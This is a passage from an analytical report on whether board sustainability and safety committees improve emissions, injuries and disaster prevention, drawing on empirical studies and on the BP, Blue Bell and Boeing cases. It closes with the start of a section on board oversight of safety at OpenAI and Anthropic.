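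These numbers come from a much smaller sample than the 71-country one Chu and colleagues used to study which companies adopt a committee. The emissions test includes only companies that disclose their emissions, which leaves 16,000 to 18,000 of about 137,000 yearly observations. The injury test has 9,000 to 10,000. A company that starts publishing its emissions only after creating a committee adds almost nothing to the estimate, because it has no earlier figure for comparison.

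Relying on reported figures creates a more awkward problem. Chu and colleagues had a good reason to use them, since data vendors' emissions estimates tend to follow a company's finances. But a company that exaggerates its progress will also report lower emissions, so some of the 8.8% could be greenwashing. The error could also go the other way, because a committee that insists on better records may uncover injuries or emissions that the company used to miss, which would hide a real improvement.

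A company can also cut its emissions by selling a dirty plant. The regression adjusts for the company's size in the year of the committee, not in the later year when emissions are measured. If an energy company sells a coal power station between those two years, its emissions fall in the data even if the new owner burns just as much coal.

### Matching adopters with similar companies

Chu and colleagues repeated the test on matched companies to reduce selection bias. They matched each company that adopted a committee, using its characteristics from the year before adoption, with a company in the same country and industry that never had one. In one version, they calculated each company's probability of adopting a committee from 13 characteristics, such as size, profitability, ownership and number of directors, and paired companies whose probabilities differed by no more than 0.01. In the other,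 they paired the companies whose characteristics were closest overall.

The first method produced very similar groups. Before matching, adopters had an average of 7.8 directors and the other companies had 6.2; afterwards, both groups had 7.7. Emissions were 8.3% lower after two years and 10.1% lower after three, both significant. The second method left larger differences between the groups and gave a 7.7% fall after three years, which was borderline significant. Injuries were 5% to 9% lower across the two methods, although not every estimate was significant.

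These results make it less likely that size or profitability explains the improvement. But the 13 characteristics don't include a company's earlier emissions or injuries, or whether they were already falling. Adding emissions from the previous few years would be a fairly simple way to improve the test.

### Where outsiders apply pressure

The fall in emissions came mainly from industries where environmental problems matter most, such as chemicals, mining and oil. In those industries, Chu and colleagues found emissions 9% lower one year after a company had a committee, 14% lower after two years and 15% lower after three. In other industries they found no significant change in any year. The difference between the two groups is clear in the first two years but could be due to chance in the third.

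The study found a similar pattern for countries. In those with above-average scores on Yale's Environmental Performance Index, which rates national environmental records, companies with a sustainability committee had emissions 10% lower after three years. In the other countries, emissions were 4% lower, which wasn't statistically significant.

This is roughly what Meyer and Rowan's argument would predict, since a committee is harder to keep for show when regulators and neighbours are watching the company's emissions. But national rules may explain part of the result. The regression's year effects don't remove changes specific to one country or region. If European governments tightened their carbon rules in the same years that European companies were creating committees, some of the rules' effect would be attributed to the committees. Chu and colleagues controlled for each country's score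 on the index and for laws requiring sustainability reports, which should reduce this error but not remove it.

The injury results don't show the same pattern. The estimates were somewhat larger in industries where social issues matter most, but the difference wasn't significant. They also didn't differ clearly between companies where socially conscious investors held more shares and those where they held fewer.

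### What changed inside the companies

Chu and colleagues also recorded whether companies had certain practices in the year after they had a committee. For every 100 companies, their estimates imply about 19 more environmental and social policies, 26 more initiatives, 9 more training programmes, 17 more reporting practices and 12 more cases of tying executives' pay to sustainability or other non-financial targets.

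These changes are a plausible way for boards to influence what happens at the plant. A committee can ask for an energy policy and persuade the pay committee to tie pay to it. But one extra initiative for every four companies seems too few to produce a 9% fall in average emissions, unless those initiatives were unusually large. The count records only whether an initiative exists, not its size, so the small increase is a reason for doubt but not a refutation.

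The growth in reporting also matters for greenwashing, because a company can reduce its emissions while exaggerating its progress more. Suppose a company cuts emissions by 1% and claims 4%, an overstatement of 3 percentage points. It then creates a committee, cuts emissions by 9% and claims 20%, which raises the overstatement to 11 points.

Some of the additional reporting practices, such as hiring an outside firm to check the report, might make claims more reliable. But Chu and colleagues didn't measure companies' claims, so their findings cover performance and not the gap between claims and performance.

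### Committees required by law

Chu and colleagues tested whether requiring companies to have a sustainability committee reduces emissions and injuries, using the requirements that South Africa introduced in 2010 and India in 2014. They left out Indian and South African companies that already had a committee. They found no significant effect on either outcome and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a mandate.

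Their explanation for the result is that a company that chooses to have a committee has weighed the costs and expects it to be useful, while a company that has to have one may do the minimum. This is reasonable, but the estimates don't fit it very well.

| Outcome | Voluntary committee | Mandated committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions, one year later | −0.6% | −8.8% |
| Emissions, two years later | −5.4% | −10.7% |
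| Emissions, three years later | −8.5% | −4.3% |
| Injuries, one year later | −6.6% | −1.6% |
| Injuries, two years later | −6.6% | −1.2% |
| Injuries, three years later | −8.6% | +8.3% |

The estimated fall in emissions over the first two years was larger with mandated committees than with voluntary ones, but the mandated estimates are too imprecise to be statistically significant. For example, the plausible range for the two-year effect runs from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 3%. The two added countries contributed fewer than 1,000 yearly observations for emissions and about 500 for injuries. These results don't rule out an effect of mandated committees on emissions, even one larger than that of voluntary committees.

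The result for injuries is more doubtful. The difference between voluntary and mandated committees in the third year is large and statistically significant, but it is the only one of six comparisons that is.

Chu and colleagues caution that other factors peculiar to India and South Africa could explain the results. This is a serious problem because each law applied to a whole class of companies at once. Anything else that changed in India after 2014, such as the price of coal or the enforcement of factory laws, would affect the estimate. The South African law also doesn't specify whether the committee has to belong to the board, so a company could comply by appointing a committee of managers. A better test would compare Indian companies just above the law's size threshold with those just below it.

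### Why another study found higher emissions

In *Board Sustainability Committees, Climate Change Initiatives, Carbon Performance, and Market Value*, Orazalin, Ntim and Malagila (2023) studied 592 non-financial companies in 35 countries from 2002 to 2019. Companies with a board sustainability committee emitted about 19% more than similar companies without one in the same year. The difference was 12% when the researchers compared companies by whether they had a committee one year earlier, and 10% for two years earlier.

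Orazalin and colleagues also scored companies on 40 climate initiatives and practices, and found that a company scoring 10 points higher out of 100 emitted about 8% more. Companies with a sustainability committee had a market value about 3% higher relative to their assets, which suggests that investors liked committees. Companies lost about the same amount of value, on average, when their emissions were twice as high. The researchers interpret these results as evidence of greenwashing, in which companies set up committees and climate programmes to impress outsiders while their emissions continue.

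The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that heavy emitters have more reason to set up committees and climate programmes. The main regressions don't control for fixed differences between companies. They compare companies only within ten broad sectors, so a steelmaker can be compared with a maker of plastic cups because both belong to "materials".

One of their additional tests comes closer to measuring the committee's effect because it controls for the company's emissions the year before. In that test, the difference shrank to 3% and was no longer statistically significant. Another test, meant to correct for selection, implies that having a committee is associated with emissions about two and a half times as high. It is hard to believe that a committee could cause such a large increase.

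The two studies differ in almost every choice that could matter.

| | Chu and colleagues | Orazalin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly observations with emissions | Up to 17,630 | Up to 7,778 |
| Share of full sample with a committee | 9% | 80% |
| What counts as a committee | A board committee with a relevant name | A database entry that can include managers' committees |
| Emissions | All reported emissions, with similar results for narrower measures | Direct emissions and those from purchased energy |
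| Main comparison | A company with itself in other years | A company with others in its sector and country |
| Delay | One to three years | None to two years |

The choice of emissions measure probably matters least, because Chu and colleagues got similar results when they counted only direct emissions and those from purchased energy. The definition of a committee matters more. If 80% of the observations in a sample have a committee, the sample must include many groups that a search of board committee names would miss. A task force of managers may have no power to question the managers who run the plants.

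The delay also helps explain why the two studies don't really conflict. Orazalin and colleagues stopped at two years, and Chu and colleagues found no significant change in emissions by then either. Once Orazalin and colleagues allowed for past emissions, their plausible range for emissions ran from about 6% lower to 12% higher, which easily includes the small early changes Chu and colleagues found. Companies with committees tend to be heavy emitters, and their emissions may still fall somewhat a few years after the committee starts work.

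### What directors of polluting companies said

Orazalin and colleagues cite an earlier study that supports their sceptical view and usefully includes interviews with directors. It covered American companies in polluting industries from 2003 to 2008. The researchers compared the companies' environmental governance, such as board committees and incentives, with three outcomes: compliance with environmental regulations, pollution prevention, and capital spending on the environment. This spending averaged $150 million, or about 0.5% of a company's assets.

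Environmental governance was mostly unrelated to all three outcomes. The main exception was some evidence that companies with environmental incentives did more to prevent pollution. This exception is plausible because, unlike creating a committee, tying pay to results changes what managers gain or lose when they act.

The directors described these arrangements mainly as protection against reputational damage and trouble with regulators, and not necessarily as a way to improve the company's environmental record further. This helps explain why a committee might leave spending unchanged. A board that only wants to avoid scandal has no reason to approve a cleaner process that nobody requires, and little reason to question a flattering claim that nobody is likely to check.

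It doesn't explain the result on compliance, though. A board worried about regulators should at least want fewer violations, but the study found no general link between committees and violations either. Perhaps the committees were ineffective even at the job the directors gave them, or perhaps companies that expected trouble were more likely to create committees, which would hide any improvement. The study can't separate these explanations, and its results may not apply outside polluting industries.

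### Forcing companies to add independent directors

The American stock exchanges' 2003 rule required boards to have a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, pay and nomination committees. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang used the rule to study workplace safety between 1996 and 2008, and describe the results in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024).

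They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at companies that had to act with the change at companies that didn't:

effect = (change at companies the rule affected) − (change at other companies)

Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 8 per 100 workers at the affected companies, and from 10 to 9 at the others. The estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 1 per 100 workers, because injuries at the affected companies would probably have fallen by 1 anyway.

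Guo and Wang found that injury and illness rates at companies that had to switch to an independent board fell by 9% of the average rate, compared with companies that did not have to switch. The chance that a workplace at the affected companies violated federal safety standards fell by 17% of the average. Two likely reasons are that these companies spent more on safety, relative to both assets and sales, and more often included safety targets in the chief executive's contract.

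This is some of the best evidence that independent directors can change what happens in a factory, because the companies didn't choose when to change their boards and the result on violations doesn't depend only on their own injury counts. The improvement was also greater at companies with more media coverage and a higher risk of lawsuits over labour issues, as one would expect from Fama and Jensen's argument about directors' reputations.

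Switching to a fully independent audit committee also made workplaces considerably safer, even though audit committees deal mostly with accounts. This suggests that a committee doesn't need "safety" or "sustainability" in its name to be useful. Directors who are used to questioning figures may ask better questions about injuries, or they may be more willing to pay for repairs once they see what accidents cost.

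One weakness is that the rule came soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened other rules on financial reporting and controls. The companies that lacked an independent board may also have had the weakest controls, so the Act may have changed them more than other companies in ways unrelated to their directors.

Independent directors don't seem to favour every kind of social spending. Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and colleagues (2020) used the same reforms in *How do independent directors view corporate social responsibility (CSR)?* and found that companies forced to add independent directors reduced their social responsibility activities, compared with companies that already complied. The researchers argue that managers had been overspending on these activities and that stronger boards stopped them. But they also found that the activities reduced the company's risk, so some of the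 spending may have been worthwhile for shareholders.

The two findings are compatible if independent directors mainly do what shareholders want. For example, a new board might stop sponsoring an arts festival and spend the money on safety guards for machines. Guo and Wang found the safety improvements mostly at companies where long-term, employee-friendly investors held an above-average share of the stock. They suggest that environmental performance may depend on ownership in the same way, but their evidence is about safety.

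For emissions, the evidence on independence points weakly in the opposite direction. In Chu and colleagues' regressions, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of independent directors was associated with about 1.4% higher emissions one and two years later. The difference was no longer significant after three years, and there was no clear difference in injuries. The regressions compare the same companies over time, without a rule that forced boards to change, so they are weaker evidence than the safety study.

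The safety study covers boards that had to become independent, so its results may not apply to boards where the chief executive is already the only insider.

### New directors or more independent ones?

A rule that forces a company to add independent directors usually brings in new people too, so the improvement might come from the directors being new rather than independent. Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2020) argued in *Renewable Governance* that boards often need what they call renewal, because even independent directors may feel loyal to the insiders who picked them. Their working paper, later published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, covers 3,293 companies in 41 countries from 2004 to 2015.

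The researchers studied two forms of board renewal. The first is majority voting in elections for directors. Under the older system, shareholders can only vote for a candidate or withhold their vote, and a candidate without a rival can win with a single vote. If one million shares support a director and three million withhold, the director is elected. Under majority voting, that director would lose, because a candidate needs more than half the votes cast. The second is having at least one woman on the board, which in many countries came about through quotas or pressure from investors.

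The measure of conventional governance covered six features: a majority of independent directors, a fully independent audit committee, a separate chair and chief executive, a moderately sized board, individual election of directors, and equal voting rights for all shares. The table shows how much higher a company's environmental score was in the year after it had each feature. The last column converts the percentages into points for a company with the average score of 54 out of 100.

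| Feature | Difference in score | In points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more of the six conventional features | +3.1% | 1.7 |
| A board without many old or long-serving directors | +7.8% | 4.2 |
| Majority voting | +9.2% | 5.0 |
| At least one female director | +14.7% | 8.0 |

These estimates compare companies within the same country, industry and year. Dyck and colleagues also examined countries where laws or outside pressure forced the changes. There, companies that added women to their boards raised their scores by 5% to 16%, and companies that adopted majority voting raised theirs by 21% to 40%. The range for majority voting is surprisingly high, at several times the ordinary estimate. This may be because other reforms came with the voting rules, or because the companies that had to change had more room to improve.

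The comparison favours renewal over formal independence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of independence. Only two of the six conventional features directly concern the share of independent directors, and a single average covers all six. The new female directors were also often independent. Dyck and colleagues cite research on Norwegian companies which found that female directors were less likely than men to be insiders. Majority voting provides clearer evidence for renewal, since it can change how directors behave without changing how many count as independent.

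It is also unclear whether a first female director matters because she is new or because she is a woman. Dyck and colleagues still found an effect after adjusting for differences between male and female directors in characteristics such as age, education and experience. *The Eco Gender Gap in Boardrooms* (Hsu et al., 2024) likewise found that no other feature of directors or boards consistently explained environmental performance better than the share of women. Evidence from California's quota for female directors suggested that the link might be causal. To test whether newness alone is responsible, researchers could compare boards that added their first woman with boards that replaced one man with another. If it is, the two changes should have similar effects.

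In family-controlled companies, neither the conventional features nor majority voting made a difference to the score, presumably because the family has enough votes to elect whomever it likes. Those with a female director still had higher scores, which suggests that a director with different views can matter even where outside shareholders have little power.

Conventional board features helped only in countries with strong disclosure rules and investor protection. Board renewal was often associated with higher scores even in countries without these, although the published version of *Renewable Governance* (2023) reports a stronger association where institutions were better and institutional investors were more motivated.

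The main limitation is that the score is a composite of about 70 items from Asset4, not a physical outcome. Some items record results, such as whether emissions relative to sales are below the industry's median, but much of the information comes from companies' own reports. Dyck and colleagues left sustainability reporting out of their governance measures and repeated the analysis with all items weighted equally, which addresses some of the problems with ratings. A renewed board could still raise the score partly by publishing more.

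The physical data suggest a smaller effect than the scores do, though the scales differ, and a score can rise by 15% without pollution falling by nearly as much. The regressions by Chu and colleagues imply that emissions and injuries are each 1% to 2% lower when women's share of board seats is ten percentage points higher. Only the injury results for the first two years are clearly significant.

The 2003 rule could help separate the effects of board renewal from those of independence. To comply, some companies had to replace directors, while others could reclassify existing ones, for instance when three years had passed since a director worked for the company (Bowen and Taillard, 2025). Reclassifying makes a board more independent on paper without changing its members. Bowen and Taillard used this distinction to study company performance, but it would work just as well for injuries. If workplaces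 became safer only where new people joined the board, formal independence would explain little of the improvement.

### Making directors personally liable

A government can also change what directors stand to lose without changing the board itself. Bucourt (2026), in *Real Effects of Personal Liability*, studied a Canadian court case that made directors and executives more worried about having to pay personally when their company released toxic chemicals. The risk increased more in some provinces than in others because their legal systems differ, so Bucourt could compare companies facing larger and smaller increases.

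Toxic releases fell by 23% where the risk of liability rose. This result covers toxic chemicals, not carbon dioxide, so it doesn't prove that liability works better than a committee. Still, the effect is large and supports the idea that willingness to act can matter as much as the board's structure. Even without a new committee, the directors and executives either already knew that their plants were polluting or found out quickly once it could cost them money.

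The case can't show how much of the change came from directors, because executives, who run the plants, faced the same risk. The improvement also cost shareholders money, as their returns fell by 2.6% relative to what would otherwise have been expected. Large companies invested in cleaner technology, but small ones cut back their operations. Part of the reduction therefore came from producing less, and other factories may have taken over some of the lost production.

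## Directors' expertise and the record of safety committees at BP, Boeing and Blue Bell

Many directors hear little about the environment, and few are fully confident that they know enough to challenge what they hear. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which directors judge their own boards. Investigators and courts have looked more critically at what boards knew before disasters at BP, Blue Bell Creameries and Boeing.

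### How often boards discuss the environment

Arribas, Canals and Ormazabal (2026), in *Corporate governance in a context of disruption*, surveyed chief executives and directors at 130 companies in 24 countries between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the respondents, 56% agreed that climate and sustainability were consistently on the board's agenda, while 26% disagreed. A third thought that their companies had reduced their focus on these subjects. Chief executives made up 28% of the respondents and may think better of their boards than an outsider would. The researchers didn't ask whether directors knew enough about the environment to oversee it.

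Directors of American public companies reported less discussion. PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) asked 638 of them how often their boards had discussed various subjects in the past 12 months. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer.

| Subject | Every meeting | Twice | Once | Not at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 12 | 19 | 22 | 47 |
| Cleaning up environmental damage | 12 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
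| Publishing more information voluntarily | 7 | 18 | 24 | 50 |
| Data security | 59 | 30 | 9 | 2 |

The third row matters most for greenwashing, because many American companies publish sustainability reports by choice. Half of these directors said their boards hadn't discussed extra voluntary disclosure in a year. Some boards may have left the subject to a committee, whose discussions respondents might not have counted. Only 8% of respondents sat on a sustainability committee. The sample also includes banks and technology companies, which have less pollution of their own to discuss. Even so, only 6% of directors thought their board should spend more time on sustainability over the next year.

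### What directors know and who tells them

The best figures on directors' knowledge of sustainability are three years old. BCG, Heidrick & Struggles and INSEAD's *The Role of the Board in the Sustainability Era* (2023) reports a survey of 879 directors in more than 45 countries. Of these, 79% said their board had a very or entirely clear understanding of the strategic risks and opportunities of sustainability. Only 29% completely agreed that they knew enough to challenge management's plans and oversee their execution, while another 50% somewhat agreed. Confidence was highest in the energy industry, where 44% completely agreed.

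A director who understands the general risks of climate change can still miss a false detail in a report. In the survey, 89% of directors named updates from management among their board's most important sources of information, and 22% named experts whom the board had hired itself. Respondents could name several sources, but 62% said their board spent too little time on outside experts' reports on sustainability.

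The same organisations surveyed 444 directors and executives a year later for Heidrick & Struggles' *Boards and Society*. While 82% said their company clearly understood how sustainability would affect its business, only about half said it could spot early warning signs. BCG sells advice to companies and Heidrick & Struggles recruits directors, so both gain if boards decide they need help. INSEAD, a business school, has less obvious reason to exaggerate.

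People who work with boards also see information as a problem. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Our annual Boardroom Bellwether report* (2026) draws on responses from more than 300 governance professionals, who support boards and senior managers. 58% said the quality of the information a board receives is a key influence on how well it scrutinises management, and 30% described a lack of effective challenge as a problem. These answers cover every subject a board deals with, and some respondents came from charities and public bodies.

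Readers can check what directors say about themselves against their qualifications. Whelan, in *Research*, reviewed the credentials of all 1,161 directors at the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, in 2023. She found that 153 of them, or 13%, had environmental credentials, nearly twice as many as in 2018. That year, only three of 1,188 directors had climate credentials, according to NYU Stern's *Corporate boards have never been more prepared*.

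Over the same five years, the number of these companies with a sustainability committee rose from 22 to 89. That is far above Spencer Stuart's figures for the S&P 500, so the count probably includes committees that combine sustainability with other duties. If each committee had four members, there would be 356 seats. Even if every director with environmental credentials held one, people without them would hold more than half. Credentials are an imperfect measure, since a former plant manager may understand emissions better than someone with a certificate. Still, the number of committees has clearly grown faster than the number of qualified directors.

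Few boards plan to change this. Only 1% of the directors in PwC's 2025 survey said their board planned to add environmental or sustainability expertise in the next year. By contrast, 32% of the roughly 520 executives surveyed for PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026) wanted it on their board, their most common choice, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *C-Suite Weighs In on Board Effectiveness* (2026). The two groups answered different questions, and a director may want an expert but know that the board has no empty seat. Still, PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors suggests that expertise isn't a priority in recruitment. Only 27% rated specialised expertise as very important in a new director, compared with 81% for fitting in with the board's culture.

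### Do environmental experts make a difference?

In *From attention to action*, Asad, Hennig and colleagues (2023) studied 1,517 companies in 15 countries from 2003 to 2016, with 11,634 yearly observations. They measured directors' environmental experience by giving one point each for an award, work with an outside body such as a charity or government agency, a relevant job, and a seat on a board committee for the environment. The average board had a total of 0.79 points across all its directors.

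The researchers expected this expertise to make a company pay more attention to its stakeholders (employees, customers, suppliers, communities and shareholders). They measured this with 34 yes-or-no questions about the company's practices, combined into a score from 0 to 1. They also expected the expertise to improve what the company did about the environment, which they measured with an Asset4 score out of 100.

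Each extra point of expertise was associated with a stakeholder score 0.006 higher (standard error 0.002) and an environmental score 0.50 points higher a year later (standard error 0.28). If a board replaced a banker with an award-winning former environmental regulator, it would gain two points of expertise and about one point out of 100 on the environmental score. The plausible range for the environmental effect just includes zero, so the evidence is stronger for greater attention than for better environmental performance.

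In the same regression, ten percentage points more board independence was associated with an environmental score about 0.4 points lower. This fits Erol and Çankaya's suggestion that independent directors who know little about the environment may not help. Appointing an outsider might therefore raise or lower a company's score, depending on what the outsider knows, although both effects are small.

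Asad and colleagues' measure of expertise makes their result harder to interpret, because a board could gain four points without anyone learning anything if the company put four existing directors on a new environmental committee. The environmental score also depends partly on what companies disclose. The researchers warn against treating their results as causal. They cite an earlier study that linked independent directors with environmental experience to lower greenhouse gas emissions. That link is more useful evidence than a change in a rating, though selection could also explain it.

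Expertise seemed to matter more where environmental legislation was likely, which Asad and colleagues judged by green parties' share of seats in parliament. If their regression measured this share as a fraction, the estimated effect of one point of expertise rises from about 0.5 points where green parties have no seats to 1.8 points where they have 5%. Green parties held only 0.6% of seats on average in the sample, so this result probably depends on a few European countries that differ from the United States in many other ways. Still, it is plausible that an expert persuades other directors more easily when a new law is coming.

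### What a disaster can reveal about a board

After a disaster, investigators can read board minutes and compare what managers knew with what directors heard. This can show what happened when a particular warning came in, which surveys and ratings can't. The cases below are about safety rather than green claims, but in both, directors have to find out whether what executives tell them is true.

Such cases can show how oversight fails, but not how often it succeeds. Suppose ten companies in an industry would each have had a disaster without a safety committee, and their committees prevent nine of the ten disasters. The public hears only about the tenth, and the inquiry reports that the company had a safety committee. A list of famous failures would therefore make even very good committees look useless.

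### BP: a committee that learned about refineries

BP had a board committee for ethics and the environment when its Texas City refinery exploded in March 2005, killing 15 workers. In January 2007, a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported that the board had monitored safety at BP's American refineries using information from management, and that the refineries' safety systems were much worse than the company believed. BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that the refineries were safe. But injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, and a refinery can have few of those while the equipment that contains explosive vapour is wearing out.

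The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, was more direct in its report two months later. It concluded that BP's directors had not effectively overseen the company's efforts to prevent major accidents, and recommended that BP appoint a director with experience of refineries and of preventing such accidents, and put that person on the committee.

BP then hired an independent expert to report to the board on safety at its American refineries, as the Baker panel had recommended. The committee, which soon added "safety" to its name, could now check what executives told it about refineries against the expert's findings, but the expert's job didn't cover offshore drilling.

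On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and starting one of the largest oil spills in history. President Obama's national commission on the spill reported in January 2011 that BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, had made a series of mistakes, and traced most of them to failures of management. One mistake was that workers on the rig misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well wasn't sealed.

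No board committee could have caught that mistake, because the workers made it only hours before the explosion. A committee could have asked earlier how often crews lost control of wells, or who checked the results of pressure tests. The Chemical Safety Board's investigators later criticised BP and Transocean for relying offshore on measures of personal injury. On the day of the explosion, managers from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. BP had learned three years earlier how misleading such a record could be, but had applied the lesson mainly to its refineries.

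Of the four conditions for correcting a claim, BP's committee most clearly lacked access to the right information about drilling. It may also have lacked expertise. BP appointed Frank Bowman to its board in November 2010, seven months after the explosion. He was a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and served on the Baker panel.

### Blue Bell and the duty of oversight

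Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream, but its board had no committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. In early 2015, the bacterium listeria contaminated its products. Three people died, and the company recalled everything it had sold, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

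A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors on the company's behalf. His lawyers used the company's records to argue that the board had heard nothing about the problem. VanHofwegen notes in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that managers allegedly received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and that the year's board minutes never mentioned them. The minutes did show that directors received some favourable information about food safety.

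A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in June 2019. At that stage, courts assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling decided only that the case could continue. The parties later settled, and no court ruled on whether the directors had broken the law.

Blue Bell's directors argued that government inspections made it unnecessary for the board to monitor food safety itself. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court disagreed because a company can comply with regulations without its board having any system for monitoring safety. An inspector reports to managers, who may not pass the report on to the board.

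The court applied a duty of oversight that Delaware judges had developed since the 1996 Caremark case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs the board of the company's central risks, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) adds that a board may breach this duty if it leaves compliance entirely to management.

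The duty is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a plaintiff has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* describes the bar for such claims as high but not insurmountable, and Jones Day didn't think the Blue Bell ruling had changed the duty much. Courts ask whether the board tried to have a system, and they leave its design largely to the directors. A board that hears a dull safety presentation every quarter and asks a few weak questions would probably satisfy the duty.

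A committee can help protect directors from shareholder claims, as a later case shows. In 2018, gas pipelines belonging to a subsidiary of the utility NiSource exploded in Massachusetts, killing one person. The NiSource board's environment, safety and sustainability committee had regularly discussed pipeline safety. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed a shareholder's claims against the directors. The minutes recorded their efforts to oversee safety, which made it hard to argue that they had neglected it entirely.

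The law therefore gives boards a reason to create a committee and keep good minutes, even if no one on the committee understands pipelines. Meyer and Rowan described something similar. Directors of polluting companies also mentioned protection against regulators and bad publicity in interviews cited by Orazalin and colleagues. But the requirement still has some force, because if Blue Bell had required managers to report every positive listeria test to the board, its directors would have had to either act or knowingly ignore the results.

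In the Blue Bell ruling, the court also doubted that one director, a former chief financial officer, could decide impartially whether the company should sue the chief executive. He allegedly owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a fundraising campaign for a local college that named a building after him. A stock exchange rule that makes former employees wait three years before they count as independent would do little to reduce that kind of gratitude.

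The duty of oversight probably gives directors little incentive to check most green claims. Contaminated ice cream could ruin Blue Bell, but few exaggerated green claims endanger a company that much, so directors have little reason to fear being sued for failing to oversee them.

### Boeing: a committee created after two crashes

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. Boeing's shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claims continue, relying heavily on the Blue Bell ruling.

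The Boeing complaint described a similar board at a much larger company. Boeing had no board committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee, which handled risk, didn't regularly discuss the subject. Managers had no fixed duty to report safety problems to the board, and what they chose to report was mostly favourable. The full board didn't hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The complaint also alleged that a leading director gave journalists a misleading account of how closely the board had monitored the aircraft's safety.

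The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The size of the payment may have frightened other boards, but the directors' insurers paid it, which makes the threat weaker than the personal liability that Bucourt studied in Canada.

By then, Boeing's board already had a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, created in 2019 with a retired admiral as chair. Boeing had also adopted several changes that a temporary board committee recommended. Engineers throughout the company would report to the chief engineer instead of to managers responsible for sales and schedules. A new safety organisation would investigate employees' concerns and report to senior management and the Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing later appointed a chief safety officer and expanded its safety management system, a set of procedures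 for finding hazards before they cause accidents.

These substantive changes gave engineers more protection from commercial pressure and gave directors the regular source of safety information that the complaint said they had lacked.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates aircraft accidents, found that four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and hadn't put the bolts back, and nobody had filled in the record that would have prompted an inspection.

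In its final findings in June 2025, the agency blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers enough training, guidance and supervision to follow its procedure for removing parts. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates Boeing, for not making the company fix repeated problems with that procedure. The agency judged Boeing's safety management system inadequate because the system hadn't identified and reduced such risks in advance.

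The last of these findings is the most troubling for the committee, since the safety management system was one of its main ways of learning about problems in the factories. Boeing strengthened its oversight after a design failure, and its next serious failure was in manufacturing, much as BP had improved its monitoring of refineries before an accident at a well. In both cases, directors may have paid most attention to whatever had gone wrong last time. Boeing's committee may have prevented some design errors, so the Boeing accident doesn't show that it achieved nothing. But the repeated problems with removing parts were on record before the accident, and the committee might have found them by asking which procedures workers most often broke.

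In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company. Its review of the company's safety culture found that many employees didn't understand the new safety procedures well, and that some doubted they could report problems without retaliation. A board committee that heard mainly from senior managers could therefore have received an honest but inaccurate account of conditions in the factory.

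## How the boards of frontier AI developers oversee safety

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, the frontier developer that makes ChatGPT, strengthened its board's oversight of safety after a boardroom crisis, as Boeing did after two crashes. In 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay new models, and in 2025 it promised two state attorneys general that the committee would keep that power. Its rival Anthropic relies instead on an outside trust that chooses most of its directors.

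### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors put huge pressure on the company. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

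An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal. The case still shows how hard a legal power can be to use. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but he had the support of the people who built the models and the people who funded them. Any director who later considered overruling him would know that the last attempt had failed.

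### A committee that could only advise

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, soon after Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". When OpenAI (2024) announced in August that the computer scientist Zico Kolter was joining, the committee consisted of six directors and some of the company's technical experts. The committee could only make recommendations, and one of the six directors was Altman, who was therefore helping to review work he was responsible for.

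In September, Altman left OpenAI's safety committee, Kolter became its chair, and the committee gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, according to Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

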